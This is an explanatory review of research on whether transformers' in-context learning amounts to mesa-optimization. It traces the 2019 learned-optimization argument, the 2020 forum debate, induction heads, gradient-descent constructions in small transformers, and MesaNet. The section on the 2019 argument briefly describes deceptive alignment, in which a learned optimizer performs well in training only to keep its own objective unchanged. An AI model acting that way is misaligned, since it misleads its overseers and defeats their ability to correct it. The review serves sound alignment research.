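# In-context learning as evidence of mesa-optimization in transformers

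## 2019 to 2022: the argument about learned optimizers, and the first dispute over in-context learning

Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a neural network that itself runs an optimization process, perhaps toward an objective of its own. AI safety researchers coined the term in 2019 for something they expected mainly in future systems. In-context learning is the ability of a trained large language model to get better at a task from examples in its input, with no change to the model itself. Since 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues have reported that small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learn in context by running an optimization algorithm on the input data. They have called this mesa-optimization. How far their findings bear on the 2019 concern depends on whether such a network optimizes in the original sense of the term,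 and on what it optimizes for.

### Networks, transformers and in-context learning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. Weights are the network's settings, which stay the same during a forward pass whatever the input is. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from that input.

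Developers train a network by choosing a loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are on the training data, and using an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L(w) is the loss. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next.

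A transformer represents text as a sequence of positions, each with a list of numbers called a vector. A self-attention layer uses each position's vector to compute a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. It scores the query at each position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer multiplies the value at each of those positions by its weight, then adds the sum to the vector at the query's position. Information moves between positions only through attention. Between attention layers, a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

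In-context learning became widely known with GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The blogger nostalgebraist illustrated the method with capital cities in *GPT-3* (2020). Earlier practice was to ask the model only the question, such as the capital of France. The GPT-3 researchers instead put several solved examples before the unsolved one: France with Paris, Spain with Madrid, Lithuania with Vilnius, and then Brazil with the answer left blank. On many tasks, the solved examples raise the model's accuracy without further gradient descent.

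### The 2019 argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), published the year before GPT-3 appeared, distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function, and that explicitly represents that function. The definition depends on a system's internal structure. A bottle cap reliably holds water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because no search happens inside it; its designer did the searching. Similarly, gradient descent has tuned most image classifiers to make few errors, but they do not in general optimize anything themselves. A planning algorithm that compares possible plans and picks the best is an optimizer.

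If training produces a network that meets this definition, there are two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process, which chooses weights by the base objective, normally the loss. The network is the mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose between options. Nobody writes the mesa-objective down; it is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores during training. A mesa-optimizer is simply a network that implements an optimization process, and Hubinger and colleagues warned readers not to imagine it as a subagent inside the network.

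They also distinguished the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of what the system does. Anything has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap, but only an optimizer has a mesa-objective. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why the definition depends on a system's internals. A network that searches and a network that follows rules of thumb can act identically on all the training data but behave differently on new inputs. Because training performance can't distinguish them, predicting which one will emerge requires considering what kinds of internal machinery the training process favours.

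When, then, does training produce optimizers? Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has a total of P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit cuts the space of candidates in half. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of optimization by itself in whichever situation it meets. It must spread the rest over all N situations. The total that reaches each situation is

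(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this largest. As N grows the first term shrinks and the second does not. If f(x) were x², for instance, the best value would be x = N/2 for as long as the budget P allowed it. Varied environments therefore favour networks that do their own searching. The model rests on assumptions that its inventors themselves called questionable, and they listed pressures in both directions. A bias toward short descriptions favours search, because a general maze-solver takes less space to specify than every turn of one very long maze. So does memory that carries over from step to step. A penalty on computing time works against it. For many models of 2019, which took vastly more computation to train than to run, they thought it generally better for training to do most of the optimizing and leave behind a set of well-tuned heuristics.

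Which objective a learned optimizer would have is a separate question, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrated with a maze. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and the base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent whose mesa-objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching something red earns the same score, so training does not select against it. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, that agent may navigate competently to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues called this pseudo-alignment, meaning that the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not on all other data. The most serious case they described was deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer models the training process and performs well only to keep its own objective from being modified. Such a mesa-optimizer would need an objective that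 extends beyond a single weight update.

A network could optimize internally for exactly the base objective, so proving that training produces optimizers would not settle the maze problem. Hubinger and colleagues did not expect even that proof soon. They thought that mesa-optimization would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, that inducing it earlier would probably require an artificial set-up, and that the result would be hard to judge without a precise definition of "optimizer". A footnote in their paper does cite experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues in which recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from one step to the next, had already learned optimization algorithms. But Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with networks that come to optimize because optimizing happens to help with some other task.

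### The 2020 dispute

In 2020 Adam Scholl reported, on a forum for alignment researchers, an interview that seemed to describe such a network. Matthew Botvinick, director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, said his group had trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks using reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward. After the researchers froze the weights, the network still improved at each new task, so whatever it was learning had to be in its activations. One task was a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options with unknown chances of reward. Those chances alternated between stable and volatile periods, and the frozen network revised its choices faster in the volatile ones, much as human players do. Botvinick thought this kind of learning would arise whenever reinforcement learning trains a system with memory on a sequence of similar inputs. Scholl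 called it a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and found it alarming because nobody had set out to produce it.

Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, replied that anyone who knew basic reinforcement-learning theory should have predicted the result. The agent cannot know in advance which arm gives more reward, so the best policy must try both, track the rewards and settle on the better arm, and reinforcement learning tends to find policies close to the best. An agent that plays Pong looks at where the ball is before moving, and nobody calls that the emergence of a learning algorithm. Shah argued that a policy's dependence on its observations is roughly zero evidence that the weights encode a search. Nevan Wichers gave a rule that would be enough for a similar task: nine times in ten, pick whichever image gave the best rewards over the last ten steps, and otherwise pick at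 random. Another commenter answered that published analyses of such networks point to something richer, with activations that track the statistics a Bayesian reasoner would need. That may well be right, but a network can track those statistics without searching. Hubinger sided with Shah. He did not count the result as evidence about mesa-optimization because it did not reveal anything about the network's internal structure.

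Scholl continued the argument with a related OpenAI experiment, in which a network learned to find its way through mazes, and asked how it could do that quickly and reliably without something one could reasonably call search. The disagreement was over what "search" means. If it means a particular kind of algorithm, good behaviour cannot show that a network is searching, because the network may simply have stored what good behaviour looks like. If it covers any fast adaptation, then, as Shah pointed out, every generally intelligent agent is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could make that more likely.

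Abram Demski asked why the same evidence should count for a reinforcement-learning agent and not for GPT-3, which also improves with its weights frozen. He thought it spurious to distinguish them on the grounds that text prediction sounds harmless and reinforcement learning sounds like the pursuit of goals. Memory was a more serious candidate for a relevant difference, since GPT-3 carries no internal state from one token to the next. But it has the whole preceding text available at every step, and can recompute whatever a recurrent network would have remembered. Hubinger agreed, and said he had long thought language modelling had all the features needed to produce mesa-optimizers.

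Demski's answer was to split the concept. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search, as the 2019 definition requires. A mesa-controller steers effectively toward some objective by any means, even one as simple as a thermostat's. Mesa-learning is the appearance of a learning algorithm inside a system that was only meant to learn a task, and it may or may not involve search. In *Selection vs Control*, he had already objected to reserving the word "optimization" for search. Later, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he described a continuum from brute-force search through Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess, and calculus, which finds some answers directly, to lookup tables. He saw no obvious place on it to draw a line.

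His weather example shows the same difficulty for learning. A system is trained to predict rain and sun. At first rain always lasts exactly two days, and the system learns this. If the weather it trains on is changed so that rain makes rain more likely the next day, the trained system forecasts a wet spell better after seeing one rainy day, which one could call learning from a single example. If each further day of rain also raises the chance of another, the system keeps improving as the wet days accumulate, with no further training. Finally, the rules themselves can drift, so that wet spells sometimes become more likely to continue as they lengthen, sometimes become less likely to, and sometimes follow a repeating pattern such as two days of rain and one of sun. A system that predicts well under all these conditions looks very much like a general learning algorithm, yet at every stage it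 has only acquired a better conditional model, which estimates what comes next given what came before.

This can take very little computation, as a simple example shows. Suppose the training data come from many towns, each with its own fixed chance of rain, and that all chances between 0 and 1 are equally common. For a new town with r rainy days out of n, the best forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 0.5 with no data, 0.75 after 8 wet days in 10, and about 0.79 after 80 in 100. The forecast approaches the town's true rate as data accumulate, while the formula stays fixed. A statistician would call this learning, but it involves only a count and a division, and it doesn't compare options. Demski allowed that at some level of complexity a general method of adapting might be easier to acquire than all the particular patterns, and that this might then count as mesa-optimization.

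A more skeptical reading was that GPT-3 learns nothing from its examples and only uses them to identify which familiar task it faces. nostalgebraist made this case with arithmetic. The GPT-3 researchers had supplied 50 worked sums before each test question. A model that had already learned addition from its training text would not need the fiftieth, because the first 49 would have ruled out everything except addition or some perverse imitation of it. A model that did need all 50 would have to be a general reasoner that can learn arbitrary formal systems, and nostalgebraist doubted that the researchers believed GPT-3 was one. On one set of language benchmarks, the score also rose with the first example and then stayed almost flat. The best evidence on the other side came from a test with invented words. Told that to do a "farduddle" is to jump up and down very fast, GPT-3 used the word sensibly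 in a sentence, and it succeeded in all six such trials. Training cannot have taught it the meaning of a made-up word, but six trials are few, and using a newly defined word is itself a familiar task.

Demski thought the distinction between locating a task and learning one was real but not sharp. He argued that it matters for safety because training data tightly constrain the behaviour of a model that only locates tasks, but constrain a model that learns on the fly much less, leaving more room for competent behaviour toward a goal nobody intended. After Shah's criticism, he came to regard Botvinick's result as only a small amount of evidence. He was still more worried than before, because he saw no reason why larger systems should stop moving toward general learning.

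Almost all of these arguments were based on behaviour. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined the internals of transformers and found a mechanism that involves two attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. A head in one layer records at each position which token came just before it. A head in a later layer, called an "induction head", uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model then predicts B when A appears again, whatever tokens A and B are. In the 34 transformers they studied, except those with a single layer, induction heads formed during the same short stretch of early training in which in-context learning improved sharply. Single-layer models were an exception because the mechanism needs two layers. The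 paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small attention-only models, experiments that disabled heads supported the conclusion that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

Olsson and colleagues addressed the 2019 concern about learned optimizers and reported no evidence of mesa-optimizers. By early 2022, researchers had identified a copying mechanism inside a transformer, but nobody had yet shown a mechanism that measures an error on the data in the input and reduces it step by step.

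## 2022 to 2024: small transformers that learn to run gradient descent

### One attention layer as one gradient step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which they posted in December 2022 and published the next year, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues described such a mechanism. It starts from a simplified layer called linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax function. The layer updates the vector e_j at position j by

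e_j ← e_j + P Σ_i v_i (k_i · q_j)

Here q_j is the query at position j, k_i and v_i are the key and value at position i, and P is a matrix of weights. The dot product k_i · q_j multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so each value counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query.

Now suppose the input contains pairs (x_i, y_i), and a linear model Φ, the in-context model, predicts Φx for any input x. Its squared error is L(Φ) = ½ Σ_i ‖y_i − Φx_i‖². One step of gradient descent from a starting model Φ₀, with learning rate η, changes the prediction for a new input x by

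η Σ_i (y_i − Φ₀x_i)(x_i · x)

This is the attention sum again. The keys are the old inputs, the query is the new input, the values are the errors of the starting model, and P multiplies by η. The layer computes the improved model's prediction without computing Φ itself.

In the sequence 4, 2, 1, the pairs are 4→2 and 2→1, and Φ is a single number. At Φ = 0 the gradient is −(2·4 + 1·2) = −10, so a step with learning rate 0.04 gives Φ = 0.4, and the predicted number after 1 is 0.4. Linear attention also gives 0.4, computed as 0.04 × (2·4 + 1·2) × 1. Least squares, which picks the Φ with the smallest total squared error, gives 10/20 = 0.5 and continues the halving exactly. Further gradient steps approach 0.5, with Φ = 0.48 after the second step and 0.496 after the third.

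The algebra proves that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. To test whether it would, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on regression tasks. Each task had a new random linear rule, ten solved examples and one unsolved input, and the loss was the squared error on the unsolved input. The trained layer reached the same loss as one gradient step with the best learning rate, and its predictions on 10,000 new tasks were nearly identical. Different algorithms can produce similar predictions, so they also compared weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way, because the learning rate was now too high.

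This is strong evidence about the algorithm, but a single linear layer can run few other algorithms, while deeper networks can run more. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* that other theorists have proved that the best a one-layer linear transformer can do on such regression tasks is one gradient step, in some cases with a correction for the shape of the data.

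There the match needed help. Models with several linear layers generally beat the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that the paper calls GD++ fitted them much better. At each step it also transforms the inputs by

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

where I is the identity matrix, the columns of X are the example inputs, and γ is a number to tune. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most. Plain gradient descent has to keep its learning rate low enough for the steepest direction of the loss, and so moves slowly along shallow ones. If the steepness is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, γ = 0.05 turns these into 2.5 and about 0.9, so one learning rate can serve both.

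GD++ matched both the behaviour and the weights of a two-layer model that used the same weights in both layers. To match a model with five layers, each with its own weights, GD++ needed a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, ten settings in all. The model's predictions then agreed closely with those of GD++, but mixing its weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, so the evidence for that model is mostly about performance.

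The match to gradient descent was also weaker with softmax attention, which standard transformers use. For small scores a, e^a is roughly 1 + a, so softmax attention behaves like linear attention plus an unwanted constant. A layer with one softmax head could not equal a gradient step. With two heads, the trained weights made the constants nearly cancel, which closed much of the gap. LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales activations, also made the match worse.

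These experiments supplied each input and its target together at one position, but ordinary text would separate them. In a preliminary test, von Oswald and colleagues put them at separate positions and trained a two-layer model with softmax in its first layer. Shortly before the loss fell to the level reached by one step of gradient descent, the first layer's output came to depend strongly on the neighbouring position. The researchers took this to mean that the first layer had learned to join each input to its target, which is called token binding, and that the second layer then performed the gradient step.

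### Learning to optimize by predicting sequences

Every training task in that work was a small learning problem, so training directly required a learning algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues had been more concerned with networks that come to optimize because optimizing helps with some other task.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues came closer to that case in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, posted in September 2023 and revised in October 2024. Their transformers only had to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest version, each element was a vector generated by the rule s_{t+1} = W*s_t plus noise, where W* is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Every sequence had a new W*, so a network could not succeed by memorizing one. Other sequences showed only part of the system's state or followed nonlinear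 rules.

The hypothesis was that at each position t the network fits a linear model Φ to the elements it has seen so far, by reducing

L_t(Φ) = Σ_{t'=1}^{t−1} ½‖s_{t'+1} − Φs_{t'}‖²

and then predicts Φs_t. The paper calls L_t the mesa-objective. Unlike the base objective, which covers all training sequences, L_t scores Φ on the earlier part of one sequence, and Φ exists only in the activations. The step away from explicit regression is smaller than it looks, though. For a linear system with a visible state, good prediction of the next element amounts to least squares on the earlier pairs, so the training task still rewards a regression algorithm. The paper itself gives this as part of the reason why training finds one.

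Proposition 1 of the paper adapts the earlier construction to sequences. If each position holds the current element, the previous one and an initial prediction Φ₀s_t, a single linear attention head can take one gradient step on L_t at every position at once. Stacking such layers gives a biased algorithm that is probably slower than ordinary repeated gradient descent, because no position can look ahead and the updates at earlier positions therefore rest on less data.

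Proposition 2 avoids this by preparing the data first. Its early layers approximate the vector

(Σ_{t'=1}^{t−1} s_{t'}s_{t'}ᵀ + (1/λ)I)⁻¹ s_t

and a final layer takes one gradient step with it. The term 1/λ sets a penalty on large values in Φ. This preparation is called preconditioning. In the sequence 4, 2, 1 with no penalty, the sum in the brackets is 16 + 4 = 20, so preconditioning turns the current element, 1, into 1/20. The final step multiplies this by 10 and gives 0.5, the least-squares answer. With vectors, dividing by 20 becomes inverting a matrix, and the approximation improves with each added layer.

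### What the experiments show about the algorithm

Von Oswald and colleagues first looked for token binding in seven-layer softmax transformers that received one element per position. They trained linear probes, which are linear decoders that read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. From the first layer's output at position 50, a probe could recover element 49 almost perfectly, but older elements much less well. When part of the state was hidden, it could recover elements 46 to 49, which fits the theory because the model then needs several observations to stand in for the hidden state. The first layer's attention also went almost entirely to the current and previous positions. These results establish the copying step, which is also the first half of an induction head, but they don't show what the later layers do with the copies.

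The clearest evidence about those layers comes from simplified linear-attention models that received the pairs ready-made. A single trained layer had weights that nearly matched Proposition 1, and its outputs exactly matched a gradient step when the learning rate and the starting model Φ₀ were fitted too. In six-layer models, the trained matrices consisted of blocks close to multiples of the identity matrix. Replacing each block with a single number cut the description from 3,200 parameters per head to 16, with almost no loss of performance. But the paper calls the compressed formula convoluted and could not connect it exactly to Proposition 2. The compression therefore shows that the weights contain a compact algorithm, but not that it is the proposed one.

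Probes of the intermediate steps showed that the next element became easier to decode with each layer, in both the linear and the softmax models. This would happen in almost any network that builds its prediction gradually. The preconditioned vector from Proposition 2 also became easier to decode, which is more specific evidence because a network using an unrelated method would be less likely to compute that vector. However, a probe only shows that information is present in the activations, and later layers may not use it.

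For full softmax transformers, much of the evidence comes from performance. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer models fell with sequence length in almost exactly the same way as those of three and seven steps of the algorithm in Proposition 2. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformers, so the tuning did not force the match. The match is also more informative than if both methods had reached the best possible score, because the three-step version had clear room to improve. But another iterative method could make similar progress per layer. Zheng and colleagues cite work suggesting that multi-layer attention models can run faster methods, such as Newton's.

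One experiment did intervene in the softmax models, by replacing one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the elements were vectors with enough entries, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss. The later layers therefore behaved almost linearly, as the theory requires, while the first layer needed softmax to copy precisely.

This counts against induction heads as the explanation for these tasks. On such data, an induction head averages what followed the most similar past elements, and it needs a strongly nonlinear softmax to pick those out. After 4, 2, 1 it would average the earlier successors, 2 and 1, so it could never predict 0.5. The researchers also compared least squares with similarity matching as the number of entries per element grew and sequences lengthened in proportion. Least squares stayed accurate, but similarity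 matching got worse because close matches become rare when elements can differ in many ways. The researchers ran both algorithms directly, so the comparison shows why training might prefer least squares here, and only the layer replacements show that trained transformers behave accordingly.

### When training does not find gradient descent

All this evidence comes from particular choices of data. Zheng and colleagues analysed mathematically when training produces a model that runs gradient descent. They studied a one-layer linear transformer that predicts sequences x_{t+1} = Wx_t, where W is diagonal and multiplies each coordinate by a number of absolute value 1, and they varied how the first element was chosen. They proved that under one condition on the first element, training ends exactly at weights that implement one gradient descent step from Φ = 0. The condition holds, for example,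 if the element's coordinates are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The proof also assumes that the weights start in a simple diagonal form, though simulations from random weights led to a similar structure.

Even then the learned algorithm can be poor. With normally distributed first elements, the model's prediction is on average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence. W never changes the size of a coordinate, so sequences that start with larger numbers keep them and need a smaller learning rate. But the layer has only one rate, and sequences with large numbers dominate the squared error, so most other sequences get steps that are far too small. If every first element has a single nonzero coordinate of the same size, one rate suits all sequences and the predictions become correct.

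The condition fails when the first element is always a vector of ones, and Zheng and colleagues proved that the trained layer then does not perform plain gradient descent. In simulations, it learned something like a preconditioned version. So even in the smallest model, whether training produces the algorithm in Proposition 1 depends on the data, and a model that learns the algorithm does not necessarily predict well.

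The claims about transformers in general became narrower over the same period. A workshop abstract for *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, gives the original hypothesis that transformers perform well because of "an architectural bias towards mesa-optimization", and suggests that mesa-optimization might underlie in-context learning in large language models. The revised version of October 2024 drops the claim about why transformers perform well. It says its results explain in-context learning "at least in the settings we have considered", and calls for more work outside controlled experiments. The experiments support the revised version much better, because they used small models and synthetic data and could not show that an architecture favours optimization on data where other methods work as well.

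### Competing mechanisms in later work

Research since then has found several other algorithms in small transformers. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) stayed closest to the gradient-descent account in *Softmax > Linear*, where they trained one-layer models to classify points from labelled examples in the input. Linear attention again learned a plain gradient step, while softmax attention learned a step of kernel gradient descent, in which each example's influence falls off with its distance from the new point. Softmax attention also learned to use a smaller learning rate when many examples lay close to the new point. The result extends that account to softmax and to discrete labels, which are closer to what language models predict.

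All the one-layer results are ambiguous, because a single step of kernel gradient descent from zero is also a sum of the examples' target values, weighted by similarity. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that one attention layer starting from Φ = 0 can also be described as kernel smoothing, a statistical method that estimates a value from nearby data. The attention sum for 4, 2, 1 is both a gradient step and a similarity-weighted sum of 2 and 1, and no experiment could tell these apart because they are the same calculation. The two descriptions differ only over several steps, when an optimizer measures the remaining error and corrects it. The multi-layer evidence is therefore more important to the case, even though it is less direct.

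Other tasks produce mechanisms with no repeated correction. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the current state alone sets the chances of the next. With fewer than about 94 different chains in the training data, the network memorized them. It averaged information about neighbouring states into one vector that identified the chain, then used the stored probabilities for that chain. When they moved this vector from one sequence into another, the network used the first sequence's probabilities to make predictions in the second, which is direct causal evidence of how the mechanism works. With more chains, an induction head formed and the network could handle chains it had never seen. In a middle range, up to an estimated 7,000 chains, the network learned this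 general method first, then switched to memorizing if training went on long enough.

The same architecture could either learn a task from its input or only recognize one it had seen in training, which were the two sides of the old dispute over GPT-3. Which it did depended on the variety of its training data and on which circuit developed faster. Von Oswald and colleagues used a new matrix for every sequence, the extreme case of variety, so their models had no familiar task to recognize.

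*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) examined the general method more closely, on Markov chains where the next token depends on several previous ones. Long contexts rarely repeat exactly, so an induction head that counted only exact matches would often have little data. The trained networks also gave weight to partial matches. When each sequence began with a special start token, they used it to add a fixed amount to every count, much as the rain forecast (r + 1)/(n + 2) adds one imaginary wet day and one dry one. When the next-token probabilities for different contexts were independent, this matched the best possible predictor. For these sequences, near-optimal in-context learning requires only matching, counting and dividing, without reducing an error step by step.

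## 2022 to 2026: the mesa-layer and tests on language models

The small-model results don't show which mechanism a language model uses, because ordinary text doesn't come from random matrices or Markov chains. Some researchers built least squares into a language model to see whether it helped. Others took language models already trained on text and compared their in-context learning with gradient descent.

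### An attention layer that solves least squares

Von Oswald and colleagues reasoned that if ordinary transformers spend many layers approximating least squares, a layer that computes the answer in one go should improve them. They designed such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. At each position t, it finds the in-context model Φ_t that minimizes

½ Σ_{i=1}^{t} ‖v_i − Φk_i‖² + (1/2λ)‖Φ‖²

and adds PΦ_t q_t to the vector at that position. The keys k_i serve as inputs, the values v_i as targets and the query q_t as the new input. Training sets the strength of the penalty, 1/λ, along with the weights that produce the keys, values and queries. The minimum has an exact formula:

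Φ_t = (Σ_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_iᵀ) R_t, where R_t = (Σ_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_iᵀ + (1/λ)I)⁻¹

Inverting a new matrix at every position would be slow. The Sherman-Morrison formula avoids this by computing each inverse from the one before:

R_t = R_{t−1} − (R_{t−1} k_t k_tᵀ R_{t−1}) / (1 + k_tᵀ R_{t−1} k_t), starting from R_0 = λI

In the sequence 4, 2, 1, the keys are 4 and 2 and their values are 2 and 1. With a penalty of 1, R starts at 1. The first key changes it to 1 − 16/17 = 1/17, and the second changes it to 1/21. Multiplying by 2·4 + 1·2 = 10 gives Φ = 10/21, or about 0.48, slightly below the least-squares answer of 0.5 because of the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, Φ would be 10/1,020, almost the same as the result of one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 0.001. Linear self-attention is therefore the limiting case of a mesa-layer as the penalty grows.

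On the synthetic sequences, a two-layer model with softmax attention followed by a mesa-layer predicted better than seven-layer softmax transformers when the system's state was visible, when part of it was hidden, and when the rules were nonlinear. Models built only from mesa-layers generally did worse than this hybrid, which fits the earlier finding that the first layer needs softmax for copying. But for the linear systems with a visible state, least squares is close to the best possible method, so a layer that computes it would do well regardless of how ordinary transformers work. Softmax transformers approached the hybrid's performance as they got deeper. This is stronger evidence about how they work, though any other method that improves with depth would produce the same trend.

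The same paper offers a different link to language models. After training a seven-layer transformer to predict sequences, the researchers gave it regression examples in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, and so on. Its error rose briefly before it fell, a pattern already seen in language models and called early ascent. Token binding explains the rise in the small model. If the rule is to triple a number and the input is 1, 3, 2, 6, binding every neighbouring pair produces the correct pairs 1→3 and 2→6 but also the spurious pair 3→2. Ordinary least squares had the same problem when fitted to these overlapping pairs. Inserting a specially trained separator token between examples improved the transformer considerably. Early ascent in language models could still have another cause.

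Von Oswald and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. Every model began with a softmax layer, and the later layers were all softmax, all linear or all mesa. The mesa models beat the linear ones in every configuration, both in overall loss and in how much their predictions improved over the course of a text. They were about level with the pure softmax models at two layers and behind them at four. Replacing softmax layers with exact least-squares solvers therefore did not improve on the ordinary transformer, although the original reasoning suggested it might. The researchers took the mesa models' good performance as a hint that ordinary transformers might be doing something similar, but acknowledged that these results could not settle the question.

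### MesaNet

The first mesa-layer was impractical to train at scale. Each R_t depends on the previous one, so a computer has to work through the text one position at a time and can't make full use of modern chips, which are fast because they do many multiplications at once. The recursion also becomes numerically unstable when the layer gradually forgets old data, and such forgetting helps in language modelling. At about 400 million weights, the first mesa-layer took roughly ten times as long to train as its successor and had about 23% higher perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a model that always divided its probability evenly among ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10.

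Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MESANET*, solved both problems by no longer carrying the inverse forward. Their layer keeps two running sums, G_t for the products v_i k_iᵀ and H_t for the products k_i k_iᵀ, and multiplies both by a number between 0 and 1 at each step so that old data fade. It then solves

(H_t + Λ)q* = q_t

for q*, where Λ sets the penalty, and outputs G_t q*. For 4, 2, 1 without forgetting, this means solving 21q* = 1 and multiplying the answer by 10, which gives 10/21 as before. With vectors, the layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it in steps until the equation nearly holds. The main calculation in each step has the same form as linear attention, so existing methods for computing linear attention at many positions in parallel work here too.

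The researchers trained models of about 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights on SlimPajama, a large text dataset. They compared these MesaNets with transformers and with several recurrent models that differed only in the layer that moves information between positions. The recurrent models are related to MesaNet. DeltaNet, for instance, also fits a linear model to keys and values, but it takes one gradient step on the latest pair, while MesaNet finds the best fit to all pairs so far. The table shows results for the largest models after training on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity is an average over six text datasets, and the other columns give percentages of correct answers.

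| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Recalling facts from the input | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 14.58 | 37.67 | 4.19 |
| DeltaNet | 14.05 | 40.46 | 7.93 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 39.54 | 8.90 |
| MesaNet | 13.79 | 41.79 | 10.10 |
| Transformer | 13.79 | 52.27 | 6.98 |

MesaNet beat these recurrent models in every column and tied with the transformer on perplexity. According to the paper's introduction, MesaNet had lower perplexity than the transformer on SlimPajama at all three sizes, but in the detailed results the smallest transformer had the lower perplexity, at 15.81 against 16.05. At the largest size, where the two tied, MesaNet predicted better through the first several hundred tokens of a text, and the transformer predicted better after that. A plausible explanation for the transformer's advantage in recall is that it keeps the keys and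 values of all earlier tokens, while MesaNet has to compress them into matrices of fixed size without information about which ones a later question will require.

The better fit requires more computation. With k solver steps, the layer needs roughly k times as many operations as linear attention. The main experiments used 30 steps everywhere. Stopping once the answer was accurate enough cut the average to about nine with no loss of performance, because in most layers only one or two heads needed more steps as the text grew longer. The researchers still called the extra computation MesaNet's biggest shortcoming.

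MesaNet shows that fitting a linear model to the input helps predict real text, which the synthetic experiments could not show. This makes it more plausible that training would produce such a method if it could. But the solver is built into MesaNet rather than learned, and an ordinary transformer may reach the same perplexity in another way. The results give some reason to think it does. Two models running nearly the same algorithm should have similar strengths, but MesaNet and the transformer differ by more than ten percentage points in recall and do best at different points in a text.

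### Implicit fine-tuning

The most direct claim about language models came in the same month as the first gradient-descent results from small transformers. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's own weights for a particular task. They left out softmax and split attention into two parts. Attention to the question alone gives W₀q, for some matrix W₀. Attention to the examples adds Σ_i v_i(k_i · q), so the total is

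(W₀ + ΔW)q, where ΔW = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ

Gradient descent also changes a linear layer's weights by a sum of this form, Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ, where x_i is an input and e_i is an error signal multiplied by the learning rate. Dai and colleagues therefore called the values "meta-gradients".

The two sums have the same form, but e_i measures how wrong an output was, while v_i is whatever the value weights produce. In the construction for small transformers, the values had to be the errors of a starting model. Dai and colleagues' derivation doesn't require this, so it holds for every linear attention layer, including one with random weights.

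An exact weight change, even one that kept softmax, would not fix this. Suppose the context changes a layer's output from Wq to Wq + δ, for any reason. Then the weights W + δqᵀ/‖q‖² would give the same output without the context. If a weight of 3 turns an input of 2 into 6, and the context raises the output to 7, a weight of 3.5 would give 7 without the context. Such a weight change always exists, whether the context made the prediction better or worse, so finding one can't show that the network is minimizing a loss. For evidence of that, researchers would need to define a loss without reference to the weight change and show that the change lowers it. It would also help if one change worked for many questions, because the formula above gives a new one for every q.

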